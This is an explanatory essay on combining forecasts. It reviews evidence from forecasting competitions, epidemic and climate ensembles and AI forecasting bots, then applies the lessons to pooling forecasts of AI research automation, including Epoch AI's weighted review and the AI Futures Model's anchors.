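The longest record comes from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have organized since the early 1980s. The organizers release part of a large set of real data series, such as monthly sales, and entrants forecast the rest. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) traces the contests to a 1979 study that found simple statistical methods at least as accurate as complex ones, a finding many statisticians did not welcome.

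The fourth competition, described in *The M4 Competition*, tested 61 methods on 100,000 time series. It scored them partly by a percentage error that divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the outcome. The benchmark was a plain average of three versions of exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent observations the most weight. An earlier summary, *The M4 Competition* (2018), reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat the benchmark.

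The winner was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, with an error 9.4% below the benchmark's. The runner-up averaged seven statistical methods and one machine learning method, with weights chosen by a learning algorithm. *A simple combination of univariate models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020) describes a much simpler entry, the median of four standard statistical models, which finished sixth and was only slightly less accurate than the runner-up. The two entries combined different methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, but learned weights probably didn't help much, even with 100,000 series available.

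The next competition covered 42,840 series of Walmart unit sales, according to *M5 accuracy competition* (2020). Machine learning methods dominated this time, and the top three entries all used simple averages of several models. Combinations were near the top in both contests, even though the best model family changed.

### COVID-19 deaths and influenza

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting weekly forecasts from research teams in April 2020. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the hub's ensemble in its public statements. Teams submitted their forecasts as quantiles. For example, a 90% quantile of 100 deaths means a 90% chance of no more than 100 deaths.

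The hub scores forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalizes each quantile for its distance from the outcome, and more heavily if the outcome falls on the side the forecaster considered unlikely. The penalty for the quantile in the example is 4 points if there are 80 deaths and 36 if there are 120. The WIS is the average penalty over all the quantiles, so a lower score is better.

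Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 556,050 predictions of weekly deaths, made one to four weeks ahead over 79 weeks. They compared 28 models, including the ensemble and two naive models. The table shows each weighted interval score (WIS) divided by the WIS of a baseline forecast that the latest weekly count will continue.

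| Model | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes (best single model) | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 (worst score) | 3.17 | 87% |

The hub's ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model. But it was the only model to rank in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts, and the only one to beat the baseline in every location. Combining forecasts does not guarantee good scores, since one research group's own ensemble scored worst.

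Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, put the ensemble's average absolute error only about 1% below that of the best single model. However, nobody knew in April 2020 which model would turn out best, and the median model's error was about a third larger than the ensemble's.

Dudley and Eisenberg attribute the small gain to shared errors. Among a group of models that forecast cases, the average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60. By the variance formula in the previous section, averaging 28 equally accurate, unbiased models with that correlation reduces the typical error by 22%, compared with 81% if their errors were independent. The ensemble's actual error was 24% below the median model's. The close match is partly luck, because the correlation comes from case forecasts and the 24% from death forecasts. Still, it suggests that averaging dozens of models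 reduced error less than averaging two equally accurate, independent ones would have.

FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, has produced similar results. Its ensemble ranked second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that the ensemble was among the top performers every year and that no type of model was consistently best. A single model's rank can change quickly. According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026), the Influpaint model ranked 24th of 27 in one season and first of 36 in the next, after its developers improved it. Anyone who weighted models by the earlier season's scores would have given Influpaint almost no weight in the season it ranked first.

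Ensembles can also lose to a very simple forecast. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* mentions that a historical average of West Nile virus cases in the United States beat most models and their ensemble.

### Turning points

Epidemic ensembles did worst when the trend was changing. Cramer and colleagues found that models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Averaging the models does not remove this shared bias. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% range contained the outcome less than 80% of the time.

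Cases were harder to forecast than deaths because deaths rise after cases do, while no comparable signal comes before a rise in cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* analyzed 9.7 million case forecasts. The ensemble beat the baseline overall, but as the winter wave began in November 2020, its 95% ranges for the following week contained fewer than half of the outcomes in states and territories. After repeated failures of this kind, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021.

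Combined COVID-19 forecasts had similar trouble in other countries. In *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the ensemble did no better than a no-change baseline when forecasting cases three and four weeks ahead. The Australian ensemble tended to overestimate the peaks of waves and underestimate their beginnings and ends, according to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*.

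A model that anticipates one turning point can miss the next. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes how only one model, Karlen-pypm, predicted rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave in July 2021. A median gives such a forecast almost no influence. But a few weeks later, as the wave began to recede, Karlen-pypm predicted continued growth and had the worst score of all the models.

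### Trained weights against a simple median

Ray and colleagues also tested whether past scores could improve the hub's ensemble. They kept the ten models with the best recent scores and gave each a weight proportional to

e^(−θ·s),

where s is the model's relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks. Each week they chose the θ that would have worked best over that period. If θ = 0, all ten models count equally. If θ = 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.6 gets about seven times the weight of one that only matches the baseline.

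They fixed the method in May 2021 and scored it on new forecasts until March 2022. For US deaths, the trained ensemble beat the simple median of all the models in nearly every week. It did worse than the median for US cases, and for both cases and deaths in Europe.

A few models had forecast deaths well for months, so their past scores were a useful basis for weighting them. For cases, the weights adjusted too late, so a model that predicted the start of a wave gained weight just as it began to overshoot the peak. Limiting any one model to 20–30% of the weight would have improved the case forecasts considerably, though Ray and colleagues found this only in hindsight. The hub adopted trained weights for deaths in November 2021 and added a 30% limit two months later.

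Using a median instead of a mean mattered more consistently. Teams occasionally submitted absurd numbers because of software errors or corrupted data, and one such forecast could badly distort the mean.

### How many models, and how different

In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) recombined models from the European COVID-19 hub into ensembles of every possible size for five countries. Accuracy usually improved most as ensembles grew from two to four models, then leveled off or rose slowly. Keeping only the best performers of the previous four weeks gave no consistent gain. In *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) concluded from US data that robust accuracy requires more than three models, with diminishing returns from adding more.

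They also found, more surprisingly, that ensembles mixing different types of model were not clearly better than ensembles of a single type. They classified models as mechanistic (simulating how infection spreads), statistical or a mixture of the two. The finding seems to contradict Dudley and Eisenberg, who urge forecasters to value models that differ from the rest.

The two findings can both be right because they rest on different measures. Dudley and Eisenberg measured how closely models' errors moved together, while Becker and colleagues looked at model type and at distances between predictions. A mechanistic model and a statistical one can make the same mistake if both rely on the same case counts. Becker and colleagues also had few single-type ensembles to compare, and their data included no near-identical models, for which a lack of diversity should be most harmful.

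### Climate models

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into cells and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Research centers run the same experiments on their own models, and scientists average the results. The average usually matches observed maps of temperature and rainfall better than almost any single model, because each model is too warm or too wet in somewhat different places.

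Averaging climate models doesn't remove the errors they share. For example, many models put too much rain in a band south of the equator in the Pacific, and so does the average. Averaging also smooths out storms and unusual years, since these happen at different times in different models. Most tests use the past and present climate, because nobody can yet score a projection for 2100.

Research centers also borrow code from one another, and some submit several versions of one model. If every pair of models has error correlation r, n models are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)·r) independent ones. A correlation of just 0.09 makes 24 models equivalent to about eight independent ones. The climate scientists Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated a similar number for 24 actual models in 2011, using a different method.

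Dudley and Eisenberg hold up climate science as a field that deliberately builds diverse ensembles. In practice, climate scientists often work with what they call "ensembles of opportunity", made up of whatever models the centers submit, so they have developed ways to correct for duplicates. A widely used scheme from Reto Knutti and colleagues gives model i a weight proportional to

exp[−(Dᵢ/a)²] / (1 + Σ exp[−(Sᵢⱼ/b)²]).

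Dᵢ is the distance between model i and observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The sum covers all models other than i. A poor fit to observations lowers the numerator, and each model very similar to model i adds almost 1 to the denominator.

Suppose an ensemble has three near copies and a fourth, very different model, all equally accurate. The denominator of the weight is about 3 for each copy and about 1 for the fourth model, so the three copies together get half of the total weight and the fourth model gets the other half. If the fourth model fits the observations worse, with D = a compared with D = 0.5a for the copies, its share falls to 32%.

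Researchers choose a by treating one model's future as the truth, weighting the other models by how well they match that model's past, and checking whether the weighted forecast comes closer to that future than a plain average does. They repeat the test with each of the other models as the truth. To choose b, they can check how similar known versions of the same model usually are.

The scheme has two weaknesses. A model can match today's climate well and still get future warming wrong, so the weights depend on which observations count toward D. Two models may also resemble each other because both are accurate, and the denominator would still lower their weights.

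### AI forecasting systems

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes an AI that wrote programs to forecast COVID-19 hospitalizations. Its best model had an average weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) of 26, compared with 29 for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble. Fourteen approaches beat the ensemble, and ten of them were hybrids that the AI had made by combining existing models. The comparison was retrospective and covered only three forecast dates.

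A stronger test followed in the 2025–26 season. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write models to forecast influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus. An ensemble of these models, scored in real time, consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles. One system wrote all the models, but they used different methods, so the ensemble combined different models rather than repeated runs.

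The forecasting website Metaculus also runs tournaments in which AI systems forecast answers to general questions about world events. In a survey after the fall 2025 tournament, 86% of the prize winners reported combining several forecasts for each question. This is weak evidence that combining caused their success, because winners also used more research sources and made about four times as many calls to language models per question.

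Many bots ask one language model the same question several times and average the answers, and Metaculus's own baseline bots ask five times. Averaging removes only the random variation between runs, not errors in what the model knows or how it reasons. Still, several developers reported worse results when they cut the number of runs to save money. In two small trials, asking one model to answer as several different characters brought little or no improvement.

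Combining different language models can remove errors that are particular to one of them. The highest-ranked open-source bot in fall 2025, which finished ninth, takes the median of forecasts from several companies' models. Its developer added xAI's Grok because Grok's forecasts were less correlated with those of the other models. Mantic's best combination in tests on past questions used four different models, but the company had not tried it in a live contest. Neither result shows how much of the bots' accuracy came from mixing models, because their developers also worked on research tools and prompts.

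The combined forecasts of a team of top bots scored worse than those of a team of professional forecasters in all four quarterly comparisons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The gaps were 11, 9, 18 and 20 points per question, though the 9-point gap could be due to chance. A 20-point gap means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. As of May 2026, professionals were still ahead of every individual bot. Most developers used one of a few leading language models, so a team of bots probably had fewer independent members than its size suggested.

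### What carries over to AI progress

Forecasts of AI research automation differ from all of these cases in how much evidence there is to score them.

| Setting | Outcomes available for scoring | Usual horizon |
|---|---|---|
| M4 competition | 100,000 data series | hours to years |
| COVID-19 deaths | 556,050 predictions | 1–4 weeks |
| Climate projections | past and present climate | decades |
| Bot tournaments | hundreds of questions | weeks to months |
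| Automation of AI research | none for the final milestones | years |

The half a million COVID-19 predictions cover only 79 weeks and a handful of waves, which often rose and fell in many states at once. They therefore provide much less evidence about turning points than about ordinary weeks. A sharp acceleration of AI progress would be a turning point, so good average scores in epidemics give little reason to trust an ensemble to predict one.

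Climate projections have the most similar horizon, but climate models are based on laws such as the conservation of energy, which will still hold in a warmer world. The exponents in the research equation may change, so a good fit to years when people did most of the research is a weak basis for weighting the models.

The case for starting with equal weights is stronger for AI than for epidemics. Trained weights helped with US deaths because some models had done well for months. No model has a comparable record of forecasting research automation, so any unequal weights have to come from judgment about the models' assumptions. Combining forecasts also protects against picking a bad model in AI, because the arithmetic behind that protection holds in any field. The size of the gain seen in other fields can't be assumed for AI, because it depends on correlations that nobody can measure without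 outcomes.

The 10,000 random draws of the Full Takeoff Model all use the same equations, so they are repeated runs of one model, not an ensemble of different ones. The European hub's data suggest that labels are also an unreliable guide to whether models are independent. Forecasters of AI progress can instead check which of a model's equations, data and parameter values come from another model, as climate scientists do when they trace shared code. GATE and the Full Takeoff Model would then count as partly dependent, because both rely on Cotra's comparisons.

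The hub's preference for a median applies less well to AI progress models. The median protected a weekly process with dozens of submissions against faulty numbers that nobody had time to check. An ensemble of AI progress models might have only four or five members, and people can examine each one. A model that disagrees with the rest may contain a bug, but it may also be the only one that includes an important feedback loop. The hub also combined forecasts quantile by quantile, but a linear pool suits AI models with different equations better, for the reasons given in the previous section.

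The CDC's withdrawal of its case forecasts is also worth copying. Its staff checked the forecast ranges against outcomes every week and stopped publishing the forecasts when outcomes fell outside the ranges too often. Nobody can check a date for full automation this way, but the models that produce the date can also forecast compute, revenue and time horizons a few months ahead. If outcomes keep falling outside the ranges of these short-term forecasts, forecasters have grounds to widen or withdraw the long-range forecast before full automation arrives.

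## Combining forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have combined AI forecasts far less often than epidemic or climate forecasts. The most explicit attempts are by Epoch AI, which weighted other people's forecasts in a 2023 review, and the AI Futures Project, which published a weighted mixture of three versions of one model in August 2026.

### Epoch AI's weighted review

Epoch AI collected ten forecasts of transformative or general AI. Five came from explicit models, and five were judgments by people who could draw on anything they knew, including the models. Eight staff members weighted the forecasts in each group separately. They estimated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each forecaster who made a judgment was to be well calibrated on this question. Epoch AI rescaled the weights to add up to 1 and averaged them across the staff.

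| Forecast | Weight | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% | 2052 |
| Model: Davidson's base rates | 0.28 | 11% | after 2100 |
| Model: past transitions in economic growth | 0.16 | 8% | after 2100 |
| Model: rate of major AI discoveries | 0.03 | 8% | after 3000 |
| Model: whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 25% | 2064 |
| Models combined | | 27% | 2089 |
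| Judgment: Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 0.40 | 60% | 2043 |
| Judgment: the Metaculus community | 0.23 | 63% | 2039 |
| Judgment: Cotra's personal forecast | 0.17 | 60% | 2040 |
| Judgment: Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 44% | 2060 |
| Judgment: survey of 738 AI researchers | 0.08 | 40% | 2059 |
| Judgments combined | | 57% | 2045 |

Epoch AI did not merge the models' forecasts with the judgments, so the combined median of 2045 covers only the judgments. The models' combined median was 44 years later. Epoch AI used a linear pool for the models because each starts from different assumptions, and its weight can represent the probability that those assumptions hold. It used the geometric mean of odds for the judgments because each forecaster had already tried to consider everything.

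The model pool depends heavily on who sets the weights. Applying each staff member's weights to the chances in the table gives anything from 16% to 41% by 2050. Equal weights give 20%, and they push the median past 2100. Epoch AI warned that the pooling rule matters even more than the weights, though for 2050 the geometric mean of odds would lower the models' combined chance only from about 29% to 24%. (The published 27% differs slightly from 29% because Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve to each forecast before pooling.)

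Rescaling the weights also hides doubt about whether any of the models is accurate. Suppose one person gives each of the five models a 20% chance of being essentially accurate, and another gives each 10%. Both end up giving each model a weight of 0.2, although the second person thinks there is a 50% chance that all five are wrong.

A reader of Epoch's review objected on the forum LessWrong that the forecasters had influenced one another. Karnofsky and Cotra often discussed the subject, and Metaculus and Samotsvety forecasters already used the biological anchors. The reader saw a severe "echo chamber effect" and preferred to give more weight to models built from base rates.

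The table supports the first part of the objection. Karnofsky also drew on several of the models, so the four judgments that relied at least partly on Cotra's framework had 92% of the weight in their group. The same framework had half of the weight among the models. The reader's remedy of putting more weight on base rates is less convincing, because knowing that forecasts share an error does not reveal its direction. Cotra's framework assumed far too little software progress, which made its dates too late, and more weight on base rates would have made the combined date even later.

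### Three anchors for one model

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model used only time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, although nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more anchors (measured trends from which the model can estimate this requirement).

- **Time horizon.** The forecaster extends METR's trend and chooses the horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder.
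- **Coding uplift.** The forecaster enters today's uplift and how fast it is rising. The model's automation curve then implies how much effective compute full coding automation needs.
- **Revenue.** The forecaster extends the relationship between capability and the leading AI company's revenue, then guesses what that company will earn when the Automated Coder arrives.

Each author runs the model separately with each anchor, then weights the results and combines them in a linear pool. All three give uplift the most weight because they are less uncertain about the uplift an Automated Coder would provide than about its time horizon. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, though. Revenue is only an indirect sign of coding ability.

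A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed from AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central values are an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. The extra speed then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the method forecasts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

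| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift of an Automated Coder | Months until it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible starting value. Starting there more than doubles the wait, because the extra speed is only 0.04 at first and must double 8.9 times. Raising the requirement to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months.

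The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months. This was lengthened to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months after considering other researchers' views. If staff always report three times the true extra speed, the starting value is wrong but the doubling time is still right. However, the surveys are not fully comparable, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

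Readers of the AI Futures Project's post questioned whether any level of uplift implies that a company could do without programmers. Making programmers 32 times faster is not the same as working without them. One reader thought managers might give whole projects to AI well before uplift reached 32x, or that top programmers might pass 32x long before managers could hand over whole projects. The requirement could therefore be less certain than the small effect in the table suggests.

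Revenue was fitted as rising tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising 15 points a year. This implies revenue growth of 10x a year, but the authors used 5–7x because they expected growth to slow. If an Automated Coder arrives when revenue is ten times its current level, it will arrive in 12 months at 10x growth a year, or in 17 months at 5x. If it arrives when revenue is 100 times its current level, both times double. Readers pointed out that better financing or wider adoption can raise revenue without any improvement in capability, and that competition can hold revenue down while capability improves.

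### The authors' forecasts and their allowances for error

Each author adjusted the model's output to account for things the model leaves out. Lifland and colleagues reported the following adjusted forecasts for the Automated Coder in August.

| Author | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
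| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland again moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He allowed less for mistakes than he had with the *AI 2027* model, because the authors had tested the new model more thoroughly. Halstead thought the new model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he reduced to 60% and 80%. He would have got similar figures by giving the model six-sevenths of the weight and the rest to an unknown model in which the Automated Coder does not arrive before 2035.

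Kokotajlo made his forecast slightly narrower, since the three anchors agreed. He also moved it one month earlier because the grading of *AI 2027* had pointed to mid-2027.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had the same model and much the same evidence, yet their medians were more than two years apart. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's forum post pointed out that the forecasts had not converged, Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". Another reader preferred that the forecasters keep their separate views. Publishing all three forecasts at least shows how much they depend on judgment.

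### Did the three methods agree independently?

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods "independently" gave nearly the same date, and took this as some reason for greater confidence. He had guessed the parameters before calculating the dates. In a footnote to their post, the AI Futures Project team accept that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift values.

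| | Time horizon | Uplift | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | METR's task results | surveys and studies of AI assistance | the leading company's sales |
| What the forecaster must guess | horizon of an Automated Coder | current uplift and its growth | revenue at the time of an Automated Coder |
| Path of effective compute | shared | shared | shared |
| Equations for research and automation | shared | shared | shared |
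| Person choosing the values | shared | shared | shared |

Because the methods share rows, they can agree on a wrong date. Suppose the three methods put the Automated Coder 20, 22 and 24 index points above today's best system. If the index grows by 15 points a year, the Automated Coder arrives in 16, 18 and 19 months. If a shortage of compute halves that growth, it arrives in 32, 35 and 38 months instead. The methods still agree closely, but their original forecasts were all more than a year too early.

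The time-horizon version can give dates decades apart, depending on whether doublings get easier. The other two anchors are much less sensitive to that choice, so their agreement with it is some evidence against the latest dates from the time-horizon version. But if the three methods' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 7%, so Kokotajlo's small adjustment was more defensible than the word "independently".

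The pace of *AI 2027* is not a separate fourth check either, because Kokotajlo led the work on that scenario and its predictions also concern time horizon, uplift and revenue.

### A surprise that the anchors shared

In November 2026, the mixture got an early test when METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

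METR's estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3x to 3x for the total acceleration, and it does not show when an Automated Coder will arrive. But it casts doubt on the equations and parameter values that all three versions of the model used to turn automation into faster progress, and adding anchors for the Automated Coder could not correct an error in those equations or values.

The authors responded with a new set of methods, this time for the Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone that follows the Automated Coder.

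| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much uplift each index point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of reported labor uplift | mid-2028 |

They also used a simple model by Davidson, which puts the milestone in 2027 if software alone can sustain an acceleration. After seeing these results, all the authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median had previously been around 2030.

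This looks like a more diverse ensemble than the August mixture, but most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so they mainly describe one company. The first row also depends on parameter combinations that the authors had recently considered unlikely, since even among Kokotajlo's runs, fewer than 4% had reached the required speed-up. If the equations are wrong, keeping only the runs that match the estimate may select parameter values that compensate for the mistake. The result also depends on the evidence used, and the forecast moved later when the authors added the requirement of a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026.

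Other forecasters had made the same error as the model. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists METR's own team among those who had not expected a substantial acceleration, and reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15–1.3x in 2026. Greenblatt's opinion had also helped persuade Kokotajlo to assume a slower rise in uplift. Pooling these people's forecasts in August would have left most of the error in place.

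Many of these forecasters then revised their forecasts in response to the same report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small world. Their simultaneous revisions should therefore count largely as one piece of evidence, and few of the forecasters could check that evidence because of Anthropic's redactions.

The new forecasts also share the assumption, which METR did not test, that automating AI research would lead to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They gave a 35–65% chance of AI reaching that level before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that evidence about automating AI research is of little use in predicting this step, which may require data from other fields that is slow to collect. Faster research at Anthropic is no reason for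 someone who already doubted this step to change their mind.

### Other combinations

*AI 2027* included an outside forecast from FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's timelines work. FutureSearch predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Showing this forecast beside the others let readers see how much the forecasters disagreed, which they could not have learned from runs of the main model.

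Toby Ord suggests mixing the forecasts of different people instead of different models. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed experts is a reason to spread probability over a wide range of dates. He writes that one "could do a lot worse" than to combine the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, who had all estimated when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's earlier. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

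Sarma and colleagues treat surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent approaches and count their common shift toward earlier dates as a stronger signal, though they do not calculate a combined date. This overstates the strength of the evidence, because survey respondents and prediction market traders can read the models and have all seen the same AI systems improve. The shift still shows that very different people found the evidence persuasive.

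AI systems may soon make it easy to build larger ensembles of forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialized AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the chance of an event. Conditional questions matter here because a forecast that assumes no slowdown is itself conditional. The institute is preparing a new test. Even accurate AI forecasters would add little independent evidence about AI timelines if they all read the same few reports.

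### Dates for different events

A reader who collects published dates will find forecasts of many different events.

| Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | November 2027 to January 2030 (three authors, August 2026) |
| AI can do 99% of AI research | about 2032 (Kwa, February 2026) |
| Full automation of remote work | 2045 (Erdil) |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (survey of AI researchers, 2023) |
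| Full automation of labor | 2116 (same survey) |

The average of Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder, Kwa's for research automation and Erdil's for remote work is about 2035, which is not the forecast for any event in the table. The forecasts in the last two rows come from the same survey but differ by 69 years, partly because the definition of the last event requires the economy to adopt the technology. Sarma and colleagues also report that rewording a question about a single event can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

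A forecaster can sometimes convert a date for one event into a date for a later one by adding a delay. In Kokotajlo's uplift-anchored runs from August, the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was November 2028, 13 months after the median for the Automated Coder. Adding 13 months to another forecaster's date for the Automated Coder gives a rough date for the Superhuman AI Researcher. But the result then depends on the AI Futures Model's assumptions about takeoff, which the original forecast may not have used.

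A similar problem arises when forecasts assume different conditions. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, while a forecast of what will happen has to allow for laws, agreements or company decisions that could slow it. Suppose a deliberate slowdown has a 30% chance, and an event has a 70% chance of happening before 2030 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. The unconditional forecast is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55%.

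Older forecasts can be impossible to convert in this way. Before August, the project's documentation implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the authors had thought little about such slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none.

### A procedure for combining them

To combine forecasts defensibly, a forecaster first defines one event clearly enough for an outsider to judge whether it has happened. For example, "AI can do 99% of AI research" is too vague without a list of tasks, a way to weight them and a standard of quality. The forecaster then fixes the conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown and a particular schedule for compute, and asks every contributor for a probability for each year. Forecasts that nobody can convert to this event and these conditions should be left out.

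The next step is to group the remaining forecasts by their inputs.

| Family | Examples | Main shared inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory simulations | AI Futures Model with each anchor, Kwa's model | research equation, similar compute schedules |
| Models of required compute | Cotra's report, Full Takeoff Model, GATE | biological comparisons |
| Capability trends | extrapolations of time horizon | METR's tasks |
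| Performance at work | Naam's estimates | usage data from OpenAI and Google |
| Base rates | Davidson's earlier model | history of technology and research |

Some forecasts belong partly to two families. The time-horizon version of the AI Futures Model, for example, uses METR's tasks as well as the research equation. Naam's estimates are a useful addition because they do not rely on benchmarks, but they are not yet a forecast of research automation. Personal forecasts and prediction markets are best kept separate from the model forecasts, as Epoch AI kept them, because they already reflect those models, and pooling them would count the best-known models twice.

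Weights should be divided among families of models first, and then among the forecasts within each family. Otherwise, a group could gain influence by publishing more versions of its model. In an invented example, four laboratory simulations give an event chances of 80%, 75%, 70% and 65%, an extrapolation from company data gives 40%, and a base-rate model gives 10%. Weighting all six forecasts equally gives 57%, while weighting the three families equally gives 41%. Someone who considers the simulations more relevant might give them half the weight and the other two families a quarter each, which gives 49%.

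The forecaster should also give some weight to a model that nobody has built. Giving it a tenth of the weight turns the 41% into a range from 37%, if the missing model would rule the event out, to 47%, if it would make the event certain. Publishing that range is more honest than rescaling the other weights as though one of the existing models must be right.

Adjustments work best when they apply to whole simulation runs. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post noticed that Kokotajlo's adjusted median for AI that outperforms top experts was a month earlier than his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, although the Superhuman AI Researcher should normally come first. Halstead avoided this kind of inconsistency in his takeoff forecast by giving more weight to runs whose Automated Coder dates fitted his adjusted forecast, so each run kept its sequence of events.

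The published result should include the forecast from each family of models and show how other reasonable weights would change the pooled forecast. In the example, the families' forecasts range from 10% to 73%, and the pooled figure depends mainly on the weight given to laboratory simulations.

Finally, each family should be used to predict the same short-term quantities on the same dates, such as next quarter's time horizon, revenue, compute and measured speed-up from AI. The AI Futures Project's February grading of *AI 2027* is a useful start but covers only one scenario. With common questions, an outside grader could compare the families' accuracy and slowly adjust their weights.

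Weighting models by their past predictions is fair only if they all answer the same questions. The AI Futures Model gave less than 4% probability to the speed-up that METR's estimate implied, which counts against it, but most other models did not give it a probability. Cutting only the AI Futures Model's weight would reward the others for avoiding a testable prediction. One surprise also affects many related measures, so a grader should not count faster research, higher test scores and faster revenue growth in the same quarter as three separate successes or failures.
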